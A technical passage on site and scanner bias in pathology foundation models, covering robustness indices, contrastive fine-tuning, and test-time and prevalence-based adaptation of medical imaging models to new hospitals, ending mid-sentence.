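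Pretraining on slides from many laboratories might make a model robust for the same reason that varied training data does. Hua and Zhou expect such models to tolerate changes in stain and scanner better than networks pretrained on everyday photographs, but they add that the evidence is mixed.

The usual self-supervised training does little to make a network discard the signature. The software typically cuts two crops from the same image and alters each at random, and the network learns to give both similar embeddings, with some safeguard against giving every image the same one. Both crops come from the same slide, so they share a stain and a scanner, and encoding these makes the crops easier to match. Random colour changes make colour less useful for matching, but noise, sharpness and compression remain useful unless the software alters them too. Nothing in the procedure teaches the network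 that liver tissue stained in different cities is the same kind of tissue.

Training on images paired with text may avoid some of this, because a caption usually describes the tissue and not the scanner. In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, CONCH, a pathology model trained this way, performed best overall, with the image-only model Virchow2 a close second. The comparison also suggests that the diversity of the pretraining data matters more than its volume. A large dataset can still come from few sources, as with the models in *Atlas 2* (2026), which were pretrained on 5.5 million slides from only three institutions.

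### Errors that come from the same centre

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) was an early test of ten public pathology models. It used 2,000 small images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, with 100 for each of the 20 available combinations of five cancers and five medical centres. For each model, the researchers trained one linear classifier to predict the cancer from the embeddings and another to predict the centre. Always giving the most common answer would be right 25% of the time in either task.

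| Model | Cancer type correct | Medical centre correct |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | 71% | 96% |
| UNI2-h | 75% | 96% |
| H-optimus-0 | 77% | 95% |
| Virchow2 | 79% | 96% |
| Phikon-v2 | 83% | 99% |

The comparison is slightly biased against biological signals, because every image carries its laboratory's stain, but some show too little tissue for anyone to identify the cancer.

The pattern of errors is stronger evidence. De Jong and colleagues also classified each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings, and examined the neighbours that contributed wrong votes. They restricted this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images, so each misleading neighbour was an image of the other cancer. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the image.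 The share was higher for every model, and above 95% for the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2.

Linear classifiers tended to fail on the same images as the neighbour vote, which de Jong and colleagues take as a sign that the centre affects linear classifiers too. That may be so, but both methods would also fail on images that are hard to read.

### Two versions of the robustness index

De Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index to compare models with a single number. It is computed from the $k$ nearest neighbours of every image, by dividing the number that share the image's biological class by the number that share its centre. A value above 1 means that neighbours share a class more often than a centre. With $k = 50$, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

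Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, changed the definition for PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. PathoROB's index ignores neighbours that share both class and centre, and those that share neither, because their closeness could come from either cause. Let $SO$ be the number of neighbours with the same class and another centre, and $OS$ the number with another class and the same centre, summed over all images. Then

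$$\text{index} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}.$$

Suppose that, of 100 neighbours, 30 share both class and centre, 36 share only the class, 24 share only the centre and 10 share neither. The 2025 ratio is $(30 + 36)/(30 + 24) = 66/54 = 1.22$. The PathoROB index is $36/(36 + 24) = 0.60$.

The ratio moves towards 1 as more neighbours share both properties. If 80 neighbours share class and centre, 12 share only the class and 8 share only the centre, the ratio falls to $92/88 = 1.05$, while the PathoROB index stays at 0.60. This may be one reason most of the published ratios are fairly close to 1. A reported robustness index of 0.9 could therefore be mediocre if it is the ratio, or excellent if it is the PathoROB index.

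A PathoROB index of 0.5 means that images have as many neighbours that share only their class as neighbours that share only their centre, but 0.5 is not always the chance level. With two classes and five centres of equal size, each image has four groups of possible neighbours that share only its class and one group that shares only its centre, so random embeddings would score about 0.8. With six classes and two centres, they would score about 0.17. A developer can therefore compare models on the same dataset, but can compare scores across datasets only if the class and centre counts match. Shuffling the embeddings among the images gives the chance level for any dataset.

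All 20 models in PathoROB had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that their scores ranged widely, from 0.463 to 0.877, and correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). Size is still an unreliable guide to any particular model's robustness. Phikon-v2 was trained on more than ten times as many images as its predecessor, Phikon, but scored lower in de Jong and colleagues' test. In the five-scanner study by Thiringer and colleagues, neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness.

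PathoROB also tests classifiers built on the embeddings. The researchers strengthen, step by step, the link between class and centre in the training data and record how much accuracy falls, much as Bender and colleagues did with two photoacoustic machines. Kömen and colleagues found that embeddings with a strong site signature could lead to major diagnostic errors.

### How many neighbours to count

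The index depends on $k$. For each model, PathoROB's procedure finds the $k$ at which a neighbour vote best predicts the biological class, and it then applies the median of these values to every model. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this can leave most of the data out of the index. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph-node tiles from Dutch hospitals, the procedure gives $k = 11$. A tile's 11 nearest neighbours usually share both its class and its centre, so none of them counts towards the index. The first neighbour that would count is typically at about rank 149.

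As a result, the share of Camelyon tiles that contribute to the index ranges from only 10% for UNI to 46% for CONCHv1.5, so the two models' scores are partly based on different images. On the two other datasets in the study, where $k$ is 71 and 61, at least two thirds of the tiles contribute. A larger $k$ on Camelyon would include more tiles, but it would also add distant neighbours that matter less to a classifier.

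Grisi and colleagues propose a margin, CRoMa, that avoids the choice of $k$. For each tile $i$, software searches outwards until it has found the five nearest tiles of each informative kind, leaving out tiles from the same slide. With $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$ as the average distances to the two groups,

$$\text{margin}_i = \frac{d_{OS}(i) - d_{SO}(i)}{d_{OS}(i) + d_{SO}(i)}.$$

If a tile's nearest neighbours of the same class from other centres lie at an average distance of 0.20, and its nearest neighbours of another class from the same centre at 0.30, the margin is $0.10/0.50 = 0.20$. A positive margin means that biology outweighs the centre for that tile. The table gives results on Camelyon for five pathology models and for DINOv2-B, a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The two accuracies in the table come from neighbour votes.

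| Model | Tumour accuracy | Centre accuracy | PathoROB index | Median margin | Tiles at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 35% |

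Tumour accuracy is high for all the pathology models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference between Virchow2 and Phikon-v2. More surprisingly, DINOv2-B (last row) has a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models that Grisi and colleagues tested, though it is also the worst at recognising tumour. Pretraining on pathology slides teaches a network more about tissue, but apparently also more about the differences between laboratories.

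The margin adds little when the goal is to rank models. On Camelyon, its ranking correlates at 0.95 with the index's ranking and at −0.94 with the accuracy of the centre vote, so a plain site classifier gives almost the same order. The margin is more useful for finding the images at risk. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has nearly twice as many tiles for which the centre outweighs the biology. Every pathology model has some of these tiles on every dataset.

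Models with higher median margins also lost less accuracy when Grisi and colleagues built a link between class and centre into the training data. Across the 20 models, the correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 for test images from familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 for those from unfamiliar ones. They measured each loss relative to the accuracy above chance, because a raw drop makes weak models look more robust than they are. For example, Prov-GigaPath's whole-slide model was only 54.8% accurate on prostate biopsies from the unfamiliar centre even without that link in the training data. Its raw drop was 1.2%, but its relative loss was 10.7%.

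The margin also depends on the number of classes. Grisi and colleagues tested four whole-slide models on 3,000 prostate biopsies, balanced across six grades and two centres, and all four had negative median margins. For each biopsy, the set contained about five times as many biopsies of other grades from the same centre as biopsies of the same grade from the other centre, so the nearest biopsy in the larger group would tend to be closer by chance. Neighbouring grades also look alike. A negative margin in such a set therefore does not by itself show that the scanner outweighs the grade.

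### A weak signature is not enough

One embedding can contain less information about its slide of origin than another and still be a worse basis for diagnosis. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on images from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient. They measured how accurately a classifier could identify the slide an image came from, and how accurately it could grade the cancer on a slide it had not seen. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on both tasks, with 90.3% for slide identification and 59.7% for grading. Virchow2 had lower accuracy on both, with 81.0% and 47.2%.

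The second figure is worse than it looks, because always answering "pattern 4", the most common grade, would average about 46%, judging by the mix of grades on each slide. The study used nine slides, all from one hospital, so its results cannot establish how the models would rank at other hospitals, but they show why the index should not be the only basis for choosing a model.

### Correcting the embeddings afterwards

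A developer who already has a model could try to correct its output. Kömen and colleagues found that combining post-hoc correction with a more robust model considerably reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte report that performance still dropped between centres after stain normalisation of the images and batch correction of the embeddings were combined.

De Jong and colleagues had expected this, arguing that the directions in the embedding that encode the centre are probably not at right angles to those that encode biology, partly because hospitals treat different patients. Removing the information about the centre would then also remove some information about biology. ComBat has the same problem when scanner and disease are correlated.

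*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* gives a second reason, concluding that a correction applied only to the model's output can remove at best part of the shift between scanners. It reached this conclusion even though it found a nearly constant offset between scanners, which suggests that subtracting the offset should be enough. The researchers tried to match images of the same tissue from different scanners, using the output of each layer of H-optimus-0 in turn, and matching worked well only in the last few layers. After retraining, the model matched images equally well about eight layers earlier, and its final matching quality was higher. This evidence is indirect because the experiment compares layers, not correction methods.

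### Learning from matched scans

Contrastive training can use pairs of images that show the same tissue under different conditions. It pulls the members of a pair together and pushes other images away. Carloni and colleagues applied this idea to the prediction of EGFR mutations in lung cancer with a loss they call ScanGen. They left the foundation model unchanged and added a small network after it. Write $h_m^{s}$ for that network's output for specimen $m$ on scanner $s$, and $D$ for the distance between two outputs. The loss is

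$$(1-\alpha)\,D(h_m^{1}, h_m^{2})^2 + \alpha\,\max\bigl(0,\; r - D(h_m^{1}, h_n^{1})\bigr)^2.$$

The first term falls as two scans of the same specimen move closer together. The second falls as scans of different specimens from the same scanner move apart, until the distance between them reaches $r$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $r = 1$, the loss is 0.29 when the two scans of one specimen are 0.4 apart and the scans of different specimens are 0.1 apart. It falls to 0.06 when these distances are 0.1 and 0.5, respectively. Training minimises this loss together with the error in predicting the mutation.

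The matched scans came from the researchers' own lung specimens, each scanned on six machines. They used 54 specimens for the ScanGen loss and 224 for testing. They measured variation across scanners as the standard deviation of the model's raw scores for each test specimen, divided by the absolute value of the mean score. This variation fell for all five foundation models, from 0.389 to 0.121 for Phikon and from 0.324 to 0.215 for H-optimus-0, but only from 0.450 to 0.414 for Prov-GigaPath. The AUROC for predicting the mutation rose slightly for all five.

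A model can improve on this measure by making more extreme predictions, because the same gap between scanners counts for less when the scores are larger. Raw scores of 0.1 and 0.3 on two scanners give a variation of 0.5, while 2.1 and 2.3 give 0.05. The main test also used the same six scanners as the training. When Carloni and colleagues trained on only three scanners and tested on all six, agreement still improved by 27%. Dissimilar scanners helped more than two from the same manufacturer.

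ScanGen's extra network must be retrained for each new diagnosis. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced SPECTRA, which adjusts the foundation model itself so that any later classifier can benefit. SPECTRA needs no diagnostic labels, only the PLISM dataset, which has 91 whole-slide images, one for each combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. The images are aligned so that each of 16,278 positions shows corresponding tissue in all of them. The researchers trained on 50 combinations and tested on the other 41, which include two scanners and three stains not used in training.

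Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw two combinations of stain and scanner at random, and 900 positions on the slide.
2. Take the tile at one position under the first combination as the query.
3. Compare its embedding with those of all 900 tiles under the second combination. One of them shows the matching tissue.
4. Adjust the model so that the match becomes more similar to the query and the other 899 tiles less similar.
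5. Do the same for every position, and in both directions.

All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising these cannot help to find the match. If $s_+$ is the similarity between query and match, and $s_j$ the similarity to another tile, the basic loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.07.$$

If the match has a similarity of 0.8 and two other tiles have similarities of 0.7 and 0.5, the fraction is 0.80 and the loss is 0.23. Raising the match's similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.06. The researchers also reweighted the tiles from similar tissue, but this made little difference to the index. They trained only small added matrices, equal in size to 3–4% of the model's weights, and kept versions trained for only 100–200 steps.

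| Model | PathoROB index, before and after | AUROC on 38 tumour tasks | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.649 → 0.687 | 0.038 → 0.039 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 0.660 → 0.678 | 0.058 → 0.044 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.675 → 0.698 | 0.039 → 0.045 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.664 → 0.690 | 0.029 → 0.038 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.673 → 0.690 | 0.040 → 0.035 |
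| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 0.661 → 0.684 | 0.045 → 0.040 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.679 → 0.688 | 0.040 → 0.045 |

The gains in the index are partly due to selection, because the researchers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. The index also averages three datasets, and one of them, Camelyon, accounts for about two thirds of Phikon-v2's gain and three quarters of Virchow2's, although few of its tiles contribute.

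The other benchmarks were not used to make that choice, so their results deserve more weight. AUROC rose for every model on the 38 tasks, which include mutations and tumour grade. On HEST, a benchmark for predicting gene activity from images, the average correlation between predicted and measured activity rose by 0.002 to 0.017. These gains are modest, and they mainly show that the embeddings did not lose useful information, since neither benchmark tests a diagnostic system at a new hospital.

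Calibration got worse on average for four of the seven models. For Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h, the change was larger than the variation between training runs. The biggest single increase in calibration error, from 0.084 to 0.234 for UNI2-h, was on a breast dataset with only 132 test images, so it may be partly noise. A developer who switches to a corrected model should still recalibrate the classifier and choose its cutoff again.

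On a task with 32 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5.0 percentage points on average. This drop would be desirable if it happened because SPECTRA weakened a shortcut. Each site code in the archive belongs to one institution and one cancer type, so a model that recognises the site can infer the cancer type. Alternatively, the training may have removed real information about the tissue, because PLISM's different stains are on neighbouring sections and the training treats any difference between their cells as irrelevant. The SPECTRA paper does not establish which explanation is right, but a test that kept whole sites out of the training data would help.

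*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, from the company Waiv, reports similar gains for ten models, with the average index rising from 0.72 to 0.87. Before the correction, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tiles from five hospitals grouped by scanner, and tiles from three hospitals with the same scanner model fell into one group. Afterwards, the embeddings grouped by whether the tiles contained tumour, although none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the correction. Waiv has released two of the corrected models but has not disclosed how it trained them, so other researchers cannot apply the method to their own models.

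Developers without matched scans can use a simpler method, which is to train a small add-on with strong augmentation. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting models.

PathoROB covers only pathology, but Kömen and colleagues offer it as a blueprint for other biomedical images. For a radiology model, the class could be the diagnosis and the centre could be the scanner. Matched pairs are harder to get in radiology because a patient usually cannot go through seven scanners, as a glass slide can. Volunteers who travel between scanners could supply some pairs, and simulation could supply others. A low index on unmatched hospital scans would be harder to interpret, because patients with the same diagnosis may differ in age or disease stage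 between hospitals.

### A selection procedure

The index is best used to shorten the list of candidates. The final choice should rest on the diagnostic task itself.

1. List the models whose licences allow the intended use, and check what their developers pretrained them on. Midnight-12k, pretrained only on The Cancer Genome Atlas, had the highest median margin on a test set from that archive but ranked seventh on Camelyon. Add a network pretrained on everyday photographs as a control.
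2. Collect labelled images from about five sites, with every class at every site and similar numbers of each. Set one further site aside.
3. Compute the embeddings, then run a site classifier and the index or margin, leaving out neighbours from the same patient. Drop models that do much worse than the rest. These measures need a label for the suspected cause, so a difference that nobody recorded, such as a change of reagent, will not show up.
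4. Look at the tiles with the lowest margins. If most of them show one tumour type or come from one site, collect more images of that kind.
5. Train the diagnostic classifier on each remaining model's embeddings, holding out one site at a time. Five models and five sites need only 25 small classifiers. If a model with a lower index does clearly better at the held-out sites, prefer it. If two models are close, averaging their predictions is worth a try: combining CONCH and Virchow2 beat individual models in 55% of tasks in the benchmark that ranked them first and second.
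6. Repeat the comparison with a corrected version of the best model, using the same patients and splits. Check calibration and the rarer classes as well as the AUROC.
7. Rescan some slides on a second machine, or simulate other stains with the protocol of Schoenpflug and colleagues, and measure sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cutoff.
8. Test the chosen model once at the site set aside in step 2, because selection will have inflated its earlier results.

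## Adapting a model to a new laboratory

Even a carefully chosen model may need adjusting at the hospital that will use it. The possible adjustments depend mainly on whether the hospital can supply labelled images, unlabelled images, or only an estimate of how common the disease is.

### With some labelled images

The smallest adjustment is to move the cutoff. A hospital that wants a sensitivity of 0.90 can run the model on local patients known to have the disease and set the cutoff at the score that 90% of them exceed. In the earlier example of a scanner that lowered every score by 0.5, lowering the cutoff by 0.5 restores the original sensitivity and specificity.

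With 50 diseased patients, the standard error of a sensitivity of 0.90 is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/50}$, or about 0.04, so the true sensitivity could be from about 0.82 to 0.98. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospital would have to label about 2,500 unselected patients to find those 50. Because sensitivity depends only on patients with the disease, the hospital can instead use known cases from its archive, provided they resemble future cases.

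Recalibration corrects the probabilities themselves. A common form fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the local labels:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.42. Temperature scaling, which worked for the blood-cell classifiers once labels from the new dataset were available, is the special case with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. Given more labels, a hospital can use isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls as the original score rises. The local sample needs the usual share of diseased patients, or weights that restore it. (Developers can also prepare for poor calibration in advance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, removed fine detail from some of the training images and report a 40% lower calibration error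 on Camelyon17, with no data from the new site.)

Moving the cutoff or fitting $a$ and $b$ leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. If the ranking itself has become worse, the hospital can retrain the last layer. Let $h_i$ be the embedding of local image $i$, $y_i$ its label and $w_0$ the original weights of that layer. The new weights $w$ minimise

$$\sum_i L(w; h_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2,$$

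where $L$ is the loss and a large $\lambda$ keeps the weights close to the original ones when labels are few. If tumour and normal tissue from the new scanner have overlapping embeddings, no last layer can separate them, and the earlier layers have to change too.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

Fine-tuning continues training all the weights on local images, usually in small steps. *Deep Learning to Improve Breast Cancer Detection on Screening Mammography* (2019) shows how the benefit grows with the number of patients. The researchers fine-tuned four networks on mammograms from a second collection and tested all four on the same images from that collection.

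| Local patients | Images | Average AUROC | Range over the four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79 | 0.890 | 0.87–0.92 |
| 30 | 117 | 0.925 | 0.90–0.94 |
| 40 | 159 | 0.935 | 0.93–0.95 |
| 60 | 239 | 0.948 | 0.94–0.95 |
| 72 | 280 | 0.950 | 0.95 |

Fewer than 40 patients were enough for most of the improvement. *Fine-Tuning Approach for Segmentation of Gliomas in Brain Magnetic Resonance Images* (2021) also found that fewer than 20 local cases could help with outlining brain tumours. *Inter-vendor performance of deep learning in segmenting acute ischemic lesions* (2021) used more, roughly 300 to 400 scans, to adapt two stroke networks between Siemens and GE scanners. Their median Dice scores reached 0.832 and 0.846 on the other vendor's scans, close to the 0.86 that each scored on scans from its original vendor.

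Starting from an existing network helps most when local labels are scarce. In *NYU Breast Cancer Screening Classifier (NYU1/NYU2) retrained on BreastScreen SA data*, Condon, Trinh and colleagues (2024) applied two networks from New York to data from an Australian screening programme. The networks had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.89 on the original data.

| Network | Unchanged in Australia | Same design trained only on local data | Fine-tuned on local data |
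|---|---|---|---|
| NYU1 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| NYU2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For NYU2, the New York training made no difference once local data were used. *Development of U-Net Breast Density Segmentation Method for Fat-Sat MR Images* (2021) found that the benefit of earlier training shrinks as the number of new training cases grows. After a change to an MRI protocol that suppresses the signal from fat, earlier training helped mainly when there were fewer than about 30 cases for outlining the breast, or 80 for outlining the glandular tissue.

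When a model is adapted to a new hospital, the choice of cases to label can matter more than their number. In *Interinstitutional Portability of a Deep Learning Brain MRI Lesion Segmentation Algorithm*, Rauschecker, Gleason and Nedelec (2022) trained a network to outline bright lesions on FLAIR scans of 293 patients from one hospital. Its median Dice score was 0.76 there and 0.70 at a second hospital, where most scans were 3D instead of 2D. Adding 483 brain tumour cases to the training set, 198 of them from the second hospital, did not significantly improve the score at the second hospital (0.72). Adding instead only 34 cases from the second hospital, two for each of 17 diseases, raised it to 0.77. Training on images from the second hospital's scanners was therefore apparently not enough. The tumour cases may also have done some harm, because they made up more than half of the enlarged training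 set and only a few of the 17 diseases in the test were tumours.

Gains from retraining can be uneven even within one hospital. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* (2022), retraining with local slides significantly raised the AUROC for cancer in axillary (armpit) lymph nodes but not in sentinel nodes, the first to which a tumour drains. Label quality also affects measured performance. *Evaluating Recalibrating AI Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis in a New Context* (2024) reports that fine-tuning raised one mammography network's AUROC from 0.824 to 0.883 on all cases, and from 0.865 to 0.910 on cases where the readers largely agreed. AUROC was higher on the agreed cases both before and after fine-tuning, but the gain was not larger.

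Fine-tuning can make a network worse at the hospitals it was first trained for, since training on local images alone does nothing to preserve its performance elsewhere. A network that Rauschecker and colleagues trained only on 34 patients from the second hospital indicates how large the loss could be. Its Dice score was 0.74 there and 0.64 at the first. Fine-tuning has the advantage of starting from a network already trained on the original images, and mixing some of those images into each batch limits the loss. A developer can also keep a separate copy for each hospital, but then has to test and maintain every copy.

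### With unlabelled images only

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which a hospital can update without labels. Such a layer brings each feature channel to a standard scale. For a value $v$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the output is

$$v' = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images. Afterwards, the network normally uses fixed averages from the training data. Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a new scanner adds 4 to every value. The typical value is then two standard deviations too high. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the new scanner's images removes the offset and changes none of the learned weights.

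Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics cannot distinguish a change of scanner from a change of patients. Suppose tumour images average 14 in some channel and normal images average 10. If half the training images contain tumour, the mean is 12 and normal images lie 2 below it. At a hospital where a tenth of the images contain tumour, the mean is 10.4, so after recomputing, normal images lie only 0.4 below it. This moves them towards the tumour side even though the scanner is the same. If a batch mixes images from two scanners, the average suits neither. Many newer networks, including most pathology foundation models, normalise each image separately and have no batch statistics to recompute.

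Tent, a method from 2021, also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It lowers the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Tent relies on confident predictions being right more often than less confident ones, so that making the network more confident should also make it more accurate. But minimizing entropy also has a useless solution, because a network that classifies every image as normal with complete certainty has an entropy of zero.

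In self-training, a closely related method, the network labels the new images itself, and training continues as if these labels were correct, often using only images labelled with a confidence above some threshold, such as 0.9. Wrong labels can harm training. To reduce their influence, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) replaces the usual loss, $-\ln p$, with $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability of the assigned label. For $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.8$, this lowers the loss from 4.6 to 1.2.

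### Camelyon17 and RxRx1 in 2021

Rusak and colleagues tried these methods on the lymph-node images of Camelyon17 and the cell images of RxRx1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital | RxRx1, new batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.4 | 88.7 | 63.1 | 29.7 |
| New batch statistics | 97.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 29.4 |
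| Entropy minimisation | 97.6 | 92.7 | 91.6 | 29.4 |
| Self-training with the robust loss | 97.6 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 29.4 |

Recomputing the batch statistics accounts for most of the large gain at the fifth hospital, but it also raised accuracy at the training hospitals by 16.4 points. The stored statistics were evidently a poor fit even for images from those hospitals, so part of the 25-point gain at the fifth hospital probably came from fixing a problem specific to this network rather than adapting it to a new laboratory. The experiment also relied on some labels, because the researchers chose the learning rate and the number of training rounds by accuracy at the fourth hospital.

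None of the adaptation methods tested helped on RxRx1. Rusak and colleagues suggest that this is because the test images come from many batches shuffled together and each batch supplies few images. A laboratory that records the plate and the run could process one run at a time, which would avoid the mixing but not the shortage of images.

They also found side effects in experiments with artificially corrupted photographs. Adaptation raised the expected calibration error from 0.023 to 0.106, which is unsurprising because the objective rewards confidence. Entropy minimisation on the most heavily corrupted photographs lowered accuracy on the original ones from 74.2% to 68.0%. Both entropy minimisation and self-training collapsed when run for too many rounds.

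### Collapse

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) examined this failure in medical images. They trained each network on images from one Camelyon17 hospital, adapted it to each of the other hospitals, and tested it on images not used for adaptation. The table shows the results for one network, trained on images from hospital 2 in their numbering.

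| New hospital | Images that are normal | Called normal before Tent | Called normal after Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Before Tent began, the network already classified more than half of the tumour images from hospital 5 as normal, because the change in appearance had moved them across its decision boundary. Tent makes similar images more alike and their predictions more confident, so it caused the network to classify the remaining tumour images as normal too. At hospital 4, the initial bias was small, and Tent corrected most of it.

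For one network design, accuracy with Tent (averaged over the two classes) fell to about 50% for a substantial share of the 20 pairs of hospitals. The average over all pairs hides these failures, since it was 87.4% without adaptation and 87.9% with Tent. If the other pairs scored about 96%, three or four of the 20 must have fallen to about 50% to produce the average with Tent.

Running accuracy can also hide a collapse in performance. If a network classifies 90% of the first 9,000 images correctly but only 50% of the next 1,000, its running accuracy is still 86%, although it has become useless. Nielen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the network's final state on separate images.

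Their own remedy, DSBR, gives each predicted class equal influence on the loss. If there are two classes and the model predicts "normal" for 85% of images, each of those images gets a weight of $1/(2 \times 0.85) = 0.59$, and each remaining image gets $1/(2 \times 0.15) = 3.33$. The next table compares DSBR with Tent, ROID and DeYO. ROID repeatedly averages the adapted network with the original, and DeYO skips images whose predictions seem unreliable.

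| Method | Camelyon17 | Tumour slides, four organs | Mammograms | Brain tumour MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 87.4 | 86.6 | 59.4 | 42.9 |
| Tent | 87.9 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 44.3 |
| ROID | 94.8 | 87.2 | 56.6 | 44.4 |
| DeYO | 92.7 | 76.1 | 60.9 | – |
| DSBR | 96.5 | 89.9 | 62.7 | 44.0 |

DSBR never collapsed on Camelyon17, but half of those images contain tumour, which suits a method that gives the classes equal weight. In screening, where perhaps 2% of patients have the disease, it would give half the total weight to the few images classified as positive, many of them false alarms. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that its estimates may get worse when the classes are unbalanced. No method made the MRI network accurate, and its performance was not far above the 33% that guessing among three tumour types would give.

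These networks had no batch-normalisation layers, which may explain why Tent did much worse here than in the 2021 experiment. Rusak and colleagues had found the same pattern on small corrupted photographs, where entropy minimisation cut the error from 25.8% to 13.1% in a network with batch normalisation, but only from 18.6% to 18.0% in one that normalised each image separately.

The broadest comparison, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 methods for outlining rather than classification. It covered seven kinds of medical image, each with one dataset for training and another for testing. Most methods improved Dice on photographs of the back of the eye, but only six did on pathology images. The methods fell into four families, depending on whether they change the image, the internal features, the predictions or the assumptions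 about anatomy. The best family for each kind of image closed about a fifth to a half of the gap in Dice between the two datasets. For ultrasound, for example, it raised Dice from 0.48 to 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the training dataset.

The most consistent single method, SFDA-FSM, adjusts the coarse patterns in the image without changing the network. It had the highest Dice for six of the seven kinds of image, and its average gain was 0.118. Each kind was tested on only one pair of datasets, so this is weak evidence that SFDA-FSM would also be best at another hospital.

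### With only the disease rate

If the two sites differ only in how common the disease is, the hospital can correct the model's probabilities without any images. By Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of hospitals A and B, the odds of disease are the evidence in the image multiplied by the odds from prevalence alone. If the evidence is the same at both sites, only the odds from prevalence change. A probability $p$ at a site with prevalence $\pi_{\text{old}}$ therefore becomes $p'$ at a site with prevalence $\pi_{\text{new}}$, where

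$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

Suppose a model trained at 20% prevalence gives a patient a 0.80 probability of disease, and the prevalence at the new site is 2%. That probability corresponds to odds of 4, and the odds of disease before seeing the image are 0.25 at the old site and 0.0204 at the new one. The corrected odds are $4 \times 0.0204/0.25 = 0.327$, which is a probability of about 0.25. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. A hospital that wants to flag patients whose true probability exceeds 0.5 should flag those with an original score above about 0.92.

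The correction assumes that the model was well calibrated at the old site and that images within each class look the same at both sites. A new scanner breaks the second assumption, as does a hospital that sees the disease at a later stage. In the earlier example, healthy patients score 0 on average and sick patients 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the new scanner adds 0.5 to every score, any given score is weaker evidence of disease by a factor of $e$, or 2.7. The patient with a corrected probability of 0.25 then has a true probability of only 0.11.

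The new prevalence can come from local records. It is also possible to estimate it from unlabelled images, as Lipton, Wang and Smola showed in 2018. If a model flags a share $q$ of patients, then

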